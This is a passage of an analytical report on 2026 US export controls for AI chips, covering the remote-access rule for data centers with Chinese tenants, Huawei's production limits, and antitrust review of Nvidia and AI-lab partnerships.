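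These are important markets for Nvidia. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reports that the company's Singapore subsidiary had revenue of $104 billion in 2025, up 72 percent from the year before. That figure includes some sales to Taiwan and China, so it overstates the business that the new licenses affect.

### A Malaysian operator with one Chinese tenant

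Suppose a Malaysian company in Johor owns 4,000 H100s. It has rented 1,000 of them to a developer from Shenzhen since 2025 and the rest to Malaysian customers. The developer trains language models, so the exemption for recommender systems doesn't apply.

The tenant's chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. This is above the threshold, so the operator has 90 days to obtain a license if it wants to continue the service. It could also cut the tenant back to 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, and continue without a license.

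Now the operator orders ten racks of GB200s for a Malaysian bank. The seller needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia. If the Shenzhen developer still has 1,000 H100s at the site, § 744.24 applies to the order as well, even though the developer will never use the new racks. The rule covers chips going into a data center that supplies too much computing power to Chinese companies, so one large Chinese tenant affects every chip order the operator places for that building. This is presumably why Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating their Chinese customers from the others.

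If the operator cuts the tenant back to 700 H100s, only the country license remains. If it later opens a second site on the Indonesian island of Batam, connects it to the first so the two can share work, and offers the tenant 100 H100s there, the total rises to 800 chips and 12.6 million TPP. The operator then needs a license before it provides the additional chips, even though it isn't buying anything.

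A US-owned data center next door would face the same limits on the developer from Shenzhen. But it could buy the bank's ten racks without a license and would probably have them running sooner.

### The deadline and earlier deployments

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS also allowed 30 days for some shipments already on their way.

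The government and operators may disagree about whether those earlier services were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects with Chinese users significant but "contestable". BIS describes § 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls" and points out that exporters already needed a license to ship chips for companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

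The argument probably depends on the meaning of "for". If a data center company bought 30,000 chips for the use of a single Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the tenant was the real end user from the start, and that the seller therefore needed a license under the 2023 rules. The operator could reply that it owned and ran the chips, and that BIS had said in 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. It could add that a new license requirement would hardly have been necessary if the old one already covered the deal. The operator seems to have the better case when many customers share a data center, and a weaker one when it built the data center to a Chinese company's order.

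The government's earlier guidance does not settle the matter. The Commerce Department reminded exporters in May 2026 about licenses for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but it did not tell data centers to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

The dispute makes the 90-day deadline more uncomfortable for operators. Those that apply would presumably have to describe their existing Chinese business to an agency that may consider the original shipments illegal. Those that don't apply have to drop the business or risk losing their supply of chips.

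### The first weeks

Within a week of the effective date, Dell and Super Micro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to Financial Times sources cited by TechSpot. Nvidia was still working out how to comply, and it was unclear whether the halt would last. Jensen Huang, who returned as Nvidia's chief executive that week, had long argued for selling to China, but the sources saw little sign that the company would hesitate to carry out the rule.

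Cloud companies complained that BIS had not explained how to apply for the new licenses. One executive said there was "no guidance on execution" and described "sheer chaos in the region".

Banks also reacted quickly. Some stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. ByteDance was considering dropping the deal. Nanos and colleagues report that other operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

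These accounts are broadly consistent, though they come largely from unnamed people and cover only a few weeks. They suggest that the threat of losing future supply affects operators sooner than the formal licensing process does, since BIS hadn't refused anyone a license under § 744.24 by then, as far as is publicly known. It is harder to tell which part of the rule caused the disruption, because Nvidia's halt also affects buyers with no Chinese customers, who need a license only because of where they are. If BIS approves those sales quickly, most of the region's data center construction could resume without the Chinese tenants. If it is slow, much of the disruption will fall on companies that never did business with China.

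### Criticisms and replies

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the committee, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". One of those loopholes is still open. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. They can also rent from American companies, as ByteDance did from Oracle. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and none of these happens when an American company installs chips in Texas for a Chinese customer.

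In the rule's defense, the US government has far more power over a data center in Texas than over one in Johor. It can subpoena the operator's records, prosecute its managers and cut off a customer. But these powers are of limited use if nobody has to report who the customers are, and the Commerce Department never finalized its January 2024 proposal to make cloud companies check. BIS also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights in the same document. The repeal leaves a serious gap in a policy meant to keep China from training advanced models, because a Chinese company could train a very large private model in the United States and take the weights home.

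Hidden ownership is another weakness. A Chinese developer can set up a company in a third country under someone else's name, as smugglers do. The rule makes this harder because operators can no longer rely on the 2009 opinion to avoid asking questions, and a customer large enough to matter is hard to overlook. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s costs about $13 million a year, so an operator should wonder why an unknown company with no products wants that many. But an operator who wants the business may accept a poor explanation. US investigators would then have to prove what the operator knew, and they have looked into Megaspeed for about two years without charging it.

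Operators in the five countries also have reason to complain that the rules favor American clouds. A Malaysian company needs a license to buy chips for a local hospital, while an American competitor in the same city does not. The American companies were already much larger, and customers who can't wait for a license decision may move to them. The government argues that US companies are easier to supervise and have more to lose if they break the rules. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a slower process for a Malaysian operator with thorough audits and no Chinese customers. An approval for trusted operators, like the validated end user program of 2024, would suit such a company better.

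When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule, it unusually attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy staff). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The 132-page rule also took effect without advance notice or a chance to comment, as Johnson notes, so the companies it affects could not point out problems beforehand.

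The rule's origin doesn't make it invalid, because the Export Control Reform Act gives the underlying authority to the president and BIS issued the text in its own name. The Commerce Department was also involved by the end. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was finishing it. The practical objection, that BIS staff have to run a licensing system others designed, is more persuasive. One would expect this to cause problems like the lack of instructions for applicants, although haste alone could also explain that.

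### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could close the gap for data centers inside the United States by passing Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the Export Control Reform Act to cover remote access. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, whether the chips were in Johor or Texas.

The bill would also strengthen the legal basis for the November rule by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access, so BIS would not need to describe a new tenant as a transfer of hardware. Under current law, an operator could argue that no transfer takes place when its customers change, because the chips still have the same end user and the same end use, commercial cloud service. That argument might not succeed, because the act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual grounds for review in court.

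The House has passed the bill, but it was not yet law on December 4, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among the pending measures. Like the other chip bills, it lapses if the Senate doesn't act before January 3, 2027. If it became law, BIS would face much the same decisions as in November, including how much computing power a foreign customer may rent and how a cloud company should establish who that customer is. Those decisions would then affect the largest cloud market in the world, where American companies would have to do the checks that the current rule mostly requires of their foreign competitors.

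## China's response and what the controls have achieved

How much the November rule hurts Chinese AI companies depends partly on what they can buy at home. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, but cannot make enough of them. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company brought its next training chip forward by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up. China lacks the best lithography machines, many of the large chips its factories make are defective, and it produces very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

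### Lithography, yield and memory

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. ASML has never shipped one to China, and the Dutch government has withheld the export license since 2019. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers instead of 13.5. That light can't print the finest lines in one exposure, so SMIC prints a layer in several passes, each slightly shifted from the last. TSMC made its first 7nm chips this way in 2018. But the method gets slower and less accurate with each generation, because every pass must align with the earlier ones to within a few nanometers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

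Defects do the most damage to large chips. In the simplest model, the share of chips that come out without a fatal defect is

yield = e<sup>−A × D</sup>,

where A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. If D doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the yield of a phone chip of one square centimeter falls only from 90 to 82 percent. The yield of an AI chip of six square centimeters falls from 55 to 30 percent. A factory can therefore do well with phone chips and still throw away most of its AI chips. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its Ascend 910C to nearly 40 percent, from 20 percent a year earlier.

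HBM is also difficult to make, because the manufacturer has to thin memory chips, stack eight or more of them, and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. One bad layer can spoil the stack. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that China's two big memory companies, CXMT and YMTC, are having a record year, but that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. Huawei ships chips with its own brand of HBM but does not name the manufacturer.

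*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of its Ascend 960DT to supply their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In February, Huawei engineers plan to present a custom design with 4,096 data connections per stack, twice as many as the newest standard. With more connections, each one can run more slowly while the stack carries the same data, so less advanced memory might be good enough. However, a design at the conference-paper stage is still far from mass production.

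### Controls on tools and memory

The October 2022 rule restricted chipmaking tools as well as AI chips, since a ban on selling chips achieves little if the buyer can make its own. Exporters needed a license to send almost anything under US control to a Chinese factory making logic chips at 14nm or 16nm and below, or advanced memory. Americans also needed a license to support such a factory, so US toolmakers had to withdraw engineers who were servicing machines there.

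The United States doesn't make the most important lithography machines. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls in 2023, but ASML could still sell older DUV models to China. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, partly because Chinese factories were stocking up before the rules tightened.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covered both chipmaking tools and memory. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024), the controls cover 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software. BIS also added 140 organizations to the Entity List, whose members can't receive most US-controlled goods without a license.

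BIS requires a license for HBM stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter of area. A common HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimeters, or about 7 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which is well above the threshold. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, an exception allows some sales to American and allied companies operating in China.

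BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to many tools made abroad, but exempted countries such as the Netherlands and Japan that were expected to run their own controls. As introduced in 2026, the MATCH Act would give allied governments a limited time to match US restrictions on selling and servicing key tools. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies.

The annual defense bill includes the act and the two chip bills on location checks and sales to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach all three. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8, but Congress had not passed it by December 9. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports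 that Beijing had already condemned the plan in July on those grounds.

### Duties for foundries

A Chinese company can also get around SMIC's limits by having a foreign factory make its chips. In late 2024 analysts found silicon from TSMC in a Huawei AI chip. TSMC had made it for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these pieces of silicon, called dies. That is enough for a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use two each.

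The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told contract manufacturers ("foundries") to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS (2025) concluded that this warning was too weak. A customer could order dies with 40 billion transistors each and no HBM, then pay a packaging company to join two and add the memory. The finished chip would have 80 billion transistors, as many as an H100, but the foundry would have seen nothing suspicious. Customers could also misstate a chip's performance, and some contracts stopped foundries from examining the design.

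The rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip on a 16nm process or better, BIS presumes that it is a data center chip in the top control category, 3A090.a, and needs a license. The foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorized" because it is based in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, has no parent in an embargoed country, and agrees to provide information that the foundry passes to BIS.
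- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and verifies that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved verifies the count.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) points out that BIS keeps no corresponding list of approved foundries. BIS chose to count transistors because that is much easier than measuring performance from a design file. As a result, the presumption also covers large chips unrelated to AI.

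The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline for authorized designers to apply for full approval from April 13 to December 31, 2026. Designers that apply keep their authorized status for 180 days.

In November 2026, BIS narrowed the second and third routes for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. According to Morrison Foerster, access to these routes now depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS wanted more control over companies that use a third country's factories to make advanced chips. Previously, a Chinese designer could set up a shell company in Southeast Asia and order several small chips, each below the transistor limit.

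Honest designers in the same countries lose a quick route to production, and their suppliers may lose orders. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes worries at Samsung's foundry business and among Korean packaging companies.

### Counting Huawei's chips

Huawei doesn't publish its production, and estimates differ by a factor of four or more. The conversions below assume that a 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 80% of an H100's rate, and that a chip with one die runs at half the 910C's rate.

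| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, to Congress (June 2025) | 2025 | 200,000 at most | Up to 160,000 |
| SemiAnalysis (2025) | 2025 | About 800,000 | 320,000 to 640,000 |
| Bloomberg on Huawei's plans (September 2025) | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all | 480,000; 640,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, counting only HBM from CXMT | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | 200,000 to 240,000 |

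Part of the disagreement comes from counting dies rather than finished chips, since the 1.6 million dies in Huawei's plan would make at most 800,000 910Cs. Another part comes from stockpiles. SemiAnalysis included chips built from dies that TSMC had made and from foreign HBM that Huawei had bought before the December 2024 ban, while Kessler spoke of production capacity, which may have left those stocks out.

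SMIC's yield adds more uncertainty. A standard wafer has room for about 90 dies of six square centimeters, so producing 1.6 million good dies requires 59,000 wafers a year at a yield of 30 percent and 32,000 at 55 percent. Either number looks manageable, because CSIS reported that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month (600,000 a year) on its 7nm process by the end of 2025, although phone chips use many of those.

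Memory is a tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so 600,000 of them need 4.8 million. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, but that forecast was too high if no Chinese company was producing in volume by late November. Once the foreign stacks run out, Huawei's output will depend more on HBM supply than on SMIC. The request that customers bring their own memory suggests this is already happening.

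These estimates all date from 2025, and Huawei has since moved to newer chips, so the 2026 total could be well off. But only a very large error would change the comparison with the United States. Even Huawei's planned output of 640,000 H100-equivalents is less than half the capacity of Colossus 2. If the world's AI compute grew 3.3-fold again in 2026, from about 20 million H100-equivalents, that output would be about 1.4 percent of the increase. Chris McGuire estimated that Huawei made 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and projected a fall to 2 percent by 2027.

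Huawei's chips are improving more slowly than Nvidia's. According to specifications Huawei announced in 2025, its Ascend 960 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000, almost the same as the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia's GB300 has nearly four times as much.

### Telling companies not to buy

Beijing has restricted the American chips that Washington still allows. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering a graphics card that Nvidia had made for China. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centers had to use Chinese AI chips. China's competition authority opened a case against Nvidia, and customs later held up many of the H200s that BIS had approved.

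Chinese suppliers have gained from this. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer of AI chips, are set to dominate the domestic market. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take 90% of that market.

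A supplier can reach a 90 percent share of a market that is short of chips simply because its competitor has stopped delivering, so such a share isn't proof of independence. Chinese buyers placed huge orders for Nvidia's weaker graphics cards in autumn 2026, after more than a year of official discouragement, which suggests that they still prefer Nvidia's products.

### Rare earths and the truce

China can also restrict exports. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licenses for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles.

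On September 29, 2025, BIS issued a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. If SMIC owned 60 percent of a small toolmaker, for example, the toolmaker would have needed the same licenses as SMIC. Before the rule, an unlisted subsidiary could usually keep buying, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it.

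Ten days later China added five more rare earths to its export controls, along with processing equipment, battery materials and industrial diamonds. It also claimed control over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, and planned to review exports for advanced chips and chipmaking tools case by case. BIS had claimed similar control over foreign goods in its rules against China since 2022. A strict version of China's rules could have stopped parts for TSMC's and ASML's machines as well as Nvidia's chips.

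After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended its October measures for a year, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did the same with its affiliates rule, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). In November 2026, both governments extended their suspensions by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

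China still requires licenses to export the first seven rare earths it restricted. It has suspended until January 27, 2027 its separate restrictions on selling the United States gallium, germanium and other minerals used in electronics, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

The rare-earth threat won China relief from the affiliates rule, which matters because listed companies can easily use subsidiaries to get around restrictions. The threat did not undo the controls on chips, tools or HBM, or stop BIS from adding the rule on rented computing power ten days after the extension. China may be saving its strongest measures, since each use gives other countries a reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China.

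### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Investors took it as a sign that good models needed fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Many commentators concluded that export controls had failed.

V3 is weak evidence for that, because DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which were allowed under the 2022 test. The widely quoted cost of under $6 million covers the final training run at an assumed rental price and excludes the earlier research.

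DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute than its leading closed competitors. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips, but the company ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's for training.

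Other companies describe the same shortage. Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Tencent told investors in late 2025 that it would spend less than planned because of the limited supply of AI chips. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win government support, but Tencent had no obvious reason to exaggerate one to its shareholders.

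### A gap of three months

Chinese models are nevertheless close to the best. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from general benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag for open models in cybersecurity.

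A three-month lag is surprisingly short for an industry with so little compute. China held about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 based on Epoch AI's smuggling estimates, or about 14 percent based on ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Five American companies held 71 percent.

If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 27 months to match the leader's model through better algorithms alone. Their range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives 17 to 47 months. Moonshot is far ahead of that schedule, so something besides better algorithms must be helping it.

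The best Chinese developers may get a much larger share of the country's compute for their main training runs than this calculation allows for. They can also rent chips abroad. Companies behind the leaders can train on the answers of a stronger model ("distillation") and skip experiments that a competitor has already shown to be useless. These two methods save them a great deal of compute, but save much less for a company trying to lead.

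Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a company can run. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model, for customers or for its own research. Raschka's comparison covers only publicly available models, so it excludes any stronger models that American labs keep for themselves.

Chip supply alone does not explain the lag, either. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy all the chips it can pay for. Talent, priorities and the decision to publish a model evidently also matter.

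Judging the controls requires estimating what would have happened in China without them, which can be done roughly for compute. Before the October 2023 rule, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue from China and the other countries that the rule would affect. Had China kept buying a fifth of the world's supply, it would have had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It probably had between 2 and 2.8 million, which suggests that the controls reduced its compute by 30 to 50 percent. The estimate is crude because revenue does not directly measure computing power, and Chinese companies might have bought more or less than before even without the controls.

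A useful test of the controls' effect on models would compare Chinese developers' lag before and after each tightening of the rules, allowing a year or more for new chips to affect new models. It would also compare these developers with others elsewhere that have similar budgets but unrestricted access to chips. It would measure how much work each country's models do, as well as how well the best one scores. Even then, the October 2023 rule would be hard to test, because smuggling and rentals restored part of the access to chips that it cut off.

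### Slower, or sooner independent

People who think the controls work can point to SMIC's growing lag behind TSMC. SMIC reached 7nm about four years after TSMC. TSMC then reached 5nm in 2020, while SMIC brought out a process approaching it only in late 2025, and TSMC now sells 2nm chips. The gap between Chinese and American AI models has nevertheless stayed small. China lost access to EUV machines in 2019, so the 2022 rules can explain only part of SMIC's growing lag.

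Opponents answer that the controls also sent customers to Huawei, Cambricon and CXMT, and that these customers bring revenue, report faults and write software for Chinese chips. The controls do have this effect, but it is easy to overstate. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that Chinese leaders had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, so the ambition predates the controls. The worldwide jump in memory prices also contributed heavily to the record year at CXMT and YMTC.

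The ban on Nvidia's chips sends money to Huawei, but limits on lithography and HBM keep Huawei from using that money to make many more chips. The policy is therefore most likely to speed up Chinese independence if the United States blocks chips while its allies keep selling and servicing chipmaking machines, which is roughly what happened with ASML's older models in 2023 and 2024. On present evidence, the controls have considerably slowed China's supply of compute and have slowed its model development much less, without reducing its wish for independence.

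Chip production over the next two years should be more informative than another benchmark. If the world's compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, Huawei would have to increase production from 640,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 2.1 million in 2027 just to keep its small share of new supply. That would require many times the HBM that China can make today.

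## 2020 to 2026: antitrust review of chips, clouds and AI labs

The concentration of chip supply makes export controls workable, but it also concerns competition authorities. So far they have stopped one large purchase by Nvidia and studied how cloud companies fund AI labs, but they have mostly not intervened in the deals behind the biggest clusters. Since September 2026, antitrust law has also hindered AI companies that want to slow down together.

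### What each law requires

The US Clayton Act bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, so the government can challenge a merger without showing that anyone has already done something wrong. Buyers have to report large deals and wait, usually for 30 days, so that the government can sue before the companies combine.

Rules against abuse of a dominant position govern how a powerful company uses its power. Under section 2 of the US Sherman Act, a plaintiff must prove that the company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals, not just by selling a better product. The European Union's rule is similar but easier to trigger, because EU courts presume dominance at a market share of about 50 percent.

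Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade, so a company acting alone can't violate it. Courts condemn the worst kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without considering justifications. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

### A concentration index for AI chips

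Merger authorities often start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

If Nvidia has 60 percent of AI computing power, it adds 3,600 points to the index. The other 40 percent adds 400 points if four companies share it equally and 1,600 if one company has it all. The index is therefore between 3,600 and 5,200 however the rest of the market divides. For high-bandwidth memory, the three makers' shares of 50, 33 and 18 percent give an index of about 3,900.

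A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares. In a highly concentrated market, the guidelines presume harm if the increase is more than 100 points. With a 60 percent share, Nvidia would pass that threshold by buying any rival with more than about 0.83 percent of the market, since 2 × 60 × 0.83 is about 100.

The index is less useful in a monopoly case, which depends on what counts as the market. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 percent was doubtful and that 33 percent was too little. Nvidia's 60 percent is in his doubtful range, but it is a share of a total that includes the chips Google and Amazon design and largely use themselves. If a court counted only chips that any data center can buy, Nvidia's share would be much higher.

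### Arm and Mellanox

In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British processor designer, from SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm licenses its designs to most of the chip industry, including Nvidia's competitors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2021 to stop the purchase.

The FTC argued that if Nvidia bought Arm, it could withhold Arm's designs from rivals or learn their plans from the confidential information they give Arm. The agency expected the deal to harm competition in processors for cloud companies, networking chips for data centers, and driver-assistance chips for cars. Market shares had little to do with the case because Nvidia and Arm barely competed.

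Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the Arm deal in February 2022, six months before the scheduled trial. The FTC's complaint was probably not the only reason, since Britain and the EU were also investigating by then. No court tested the FTC's theory. Nvidia still uses Arm's designs, including in the GB200's processor. Amazon and Google also make Arm-based processors for their own data centers, and might have been less willing to depend on Arm if Nvidia had owned it.

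Nvidia strengthened its position in large clusters by buying the networking company Mellanox for about $7 billion. The United States and the EU cleared the purchase without conditions. China approved it in April 2020 but required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, let them buy its chips and networking products separately, and keep those products compatible with rivals' products.

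The supply condition became a problem in 2022, when the US government banned sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. If China's regulator reads the condition strictly, Nvidia can't obey both governments. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. In September 2025, during trade talks, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions and China's antitrust law, but it didn't say how.

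The timing suggests that China was at least partly using the case as leverage. In November 2025 the White House said that China had agreed to end its antitrust investigations of US chip companies as part of the trade truce.

### Inquiries into Nvidia's sales practices

French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. France's competition authority warned in a June 2024 report on generative AI of risks from Nvidia's investments in cloud companies and the industry's dependence on CUDA. Reuters reported soon afterward that the authority was preparing charges.

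In mid-2024, the US Justice Department took responsibility for antitrust review of Nvidia, and the FTC for review of Microsoft and OpenAI. According to press reports, the department was examining whether Nvidia penalized customers who also bought other companies' chips. The European Commission asked customers whether Nvidia tied sales of its chips to its networking equipment. Nvidia said that it won on merit and that customers could choose whatever suited them.

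None of the three had produced public charges by the end of 2025. One difficulty is that a shortage makes favoritism hard to prove. When every buyer gets fewer chips than it ordered, a customer that also buys from AMD can't easily tell whether Nvidia is punishing it. Investigators would need Nvidia's internal records on who got chips and why, and would have to compare customers that placed similar orders at the same time.

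The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among AI chips. The deal was too small to require EU review, but Italy asked the Commission to review it. The Commission cleared it in December 2024 after finding that customers had other options.

### Cloud companies and the labs they fund

An AI lab needs large amounts of money and compute, and a cloud company can supply both. In January 2025 FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had demanded documents under its research powers, so the study did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

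The FTC staff report found that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The investors also got rights to a share of revenue or profits, some say in the labs' decisions, and confidential technical information. FTC staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for a lab to change clouds and could leave other developers short of compute. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, called parts of this speculative.

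Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether such partnerships counted as mergers at all:

| Partnership | CMA's decision |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | Not a merger (May 2024) |
| Microsoft and Inflection | A merger, but no serious harm to competition (September 2024) |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Too small for review in Britain (September 2024) |
| Google and Anthropic | Not a merger (November 2024) |
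| Microsoft and OpenAI | Not a merger (March 2025) |

The CMA found that Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. OpenAI's growing use of other companies' compute supported the finding of no control. The CMA stressed that it had decided only whether it could review the partnership, not whether the partnership was harmless.

Microsoft's hold on OpenAI then loosened without an order from any authority. Microsoft had already given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute in January 2025, keeping only a right to match other offers. It gave up that right in October. OpenAI's need for more chips than Microsoft wanted to provide probably did more to loosen this hold than any remedy the CMA could have imposed.

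### Suppliers that finance their customers

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI built 10 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia's systems. Nvidia's investment of up to $10 billion per gigawatt would have paid for roughly a quarter of the construction, based on Colossus 2's estimated cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt. Much of the money would have come back to Nvidia as chip sales.

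Nvidia has supported other customers in different ways. It promised to buy, until April 2032, cloud capacity that CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, can't sell to others. Press reports in October 2025 said Nvidia would also invest up to $2 billion in a company set up to buy chips for Colossus 2 and rent them to xAI. AMD offered OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages as OpenAI installs AMD's chips.

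| Deal | What the parties exchange | Does US merger law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI (as planned in 2025) | Cash for shares | Yes, but nonvoting shares need no advance filing |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave | A promise to buy unsold capacity | No |
| AMD and OpenAI | Rights to buy shares | A filing may be necessary when OpenAI uses them |
| Nvidia and Groq | A nonexclusive license; staff change employers | Doubtful, and normally no advance filing |
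| SpaceX and xAI | A whole company | Yes, but common control can remove the duty to file |

A guarantee like the one Nvidia gave CoreWeave can still be illegal if it excludes rivals, for instance if Nvidia offers it only to customers that refuse to buy from AMD. A plaintiff would have to show that such terms closed off a large part of the market. Nvidia could answer that its money helps new cloud companies compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That argument is good for CoreWeave but weaker for OpenAI, which could raise money from many other investors.

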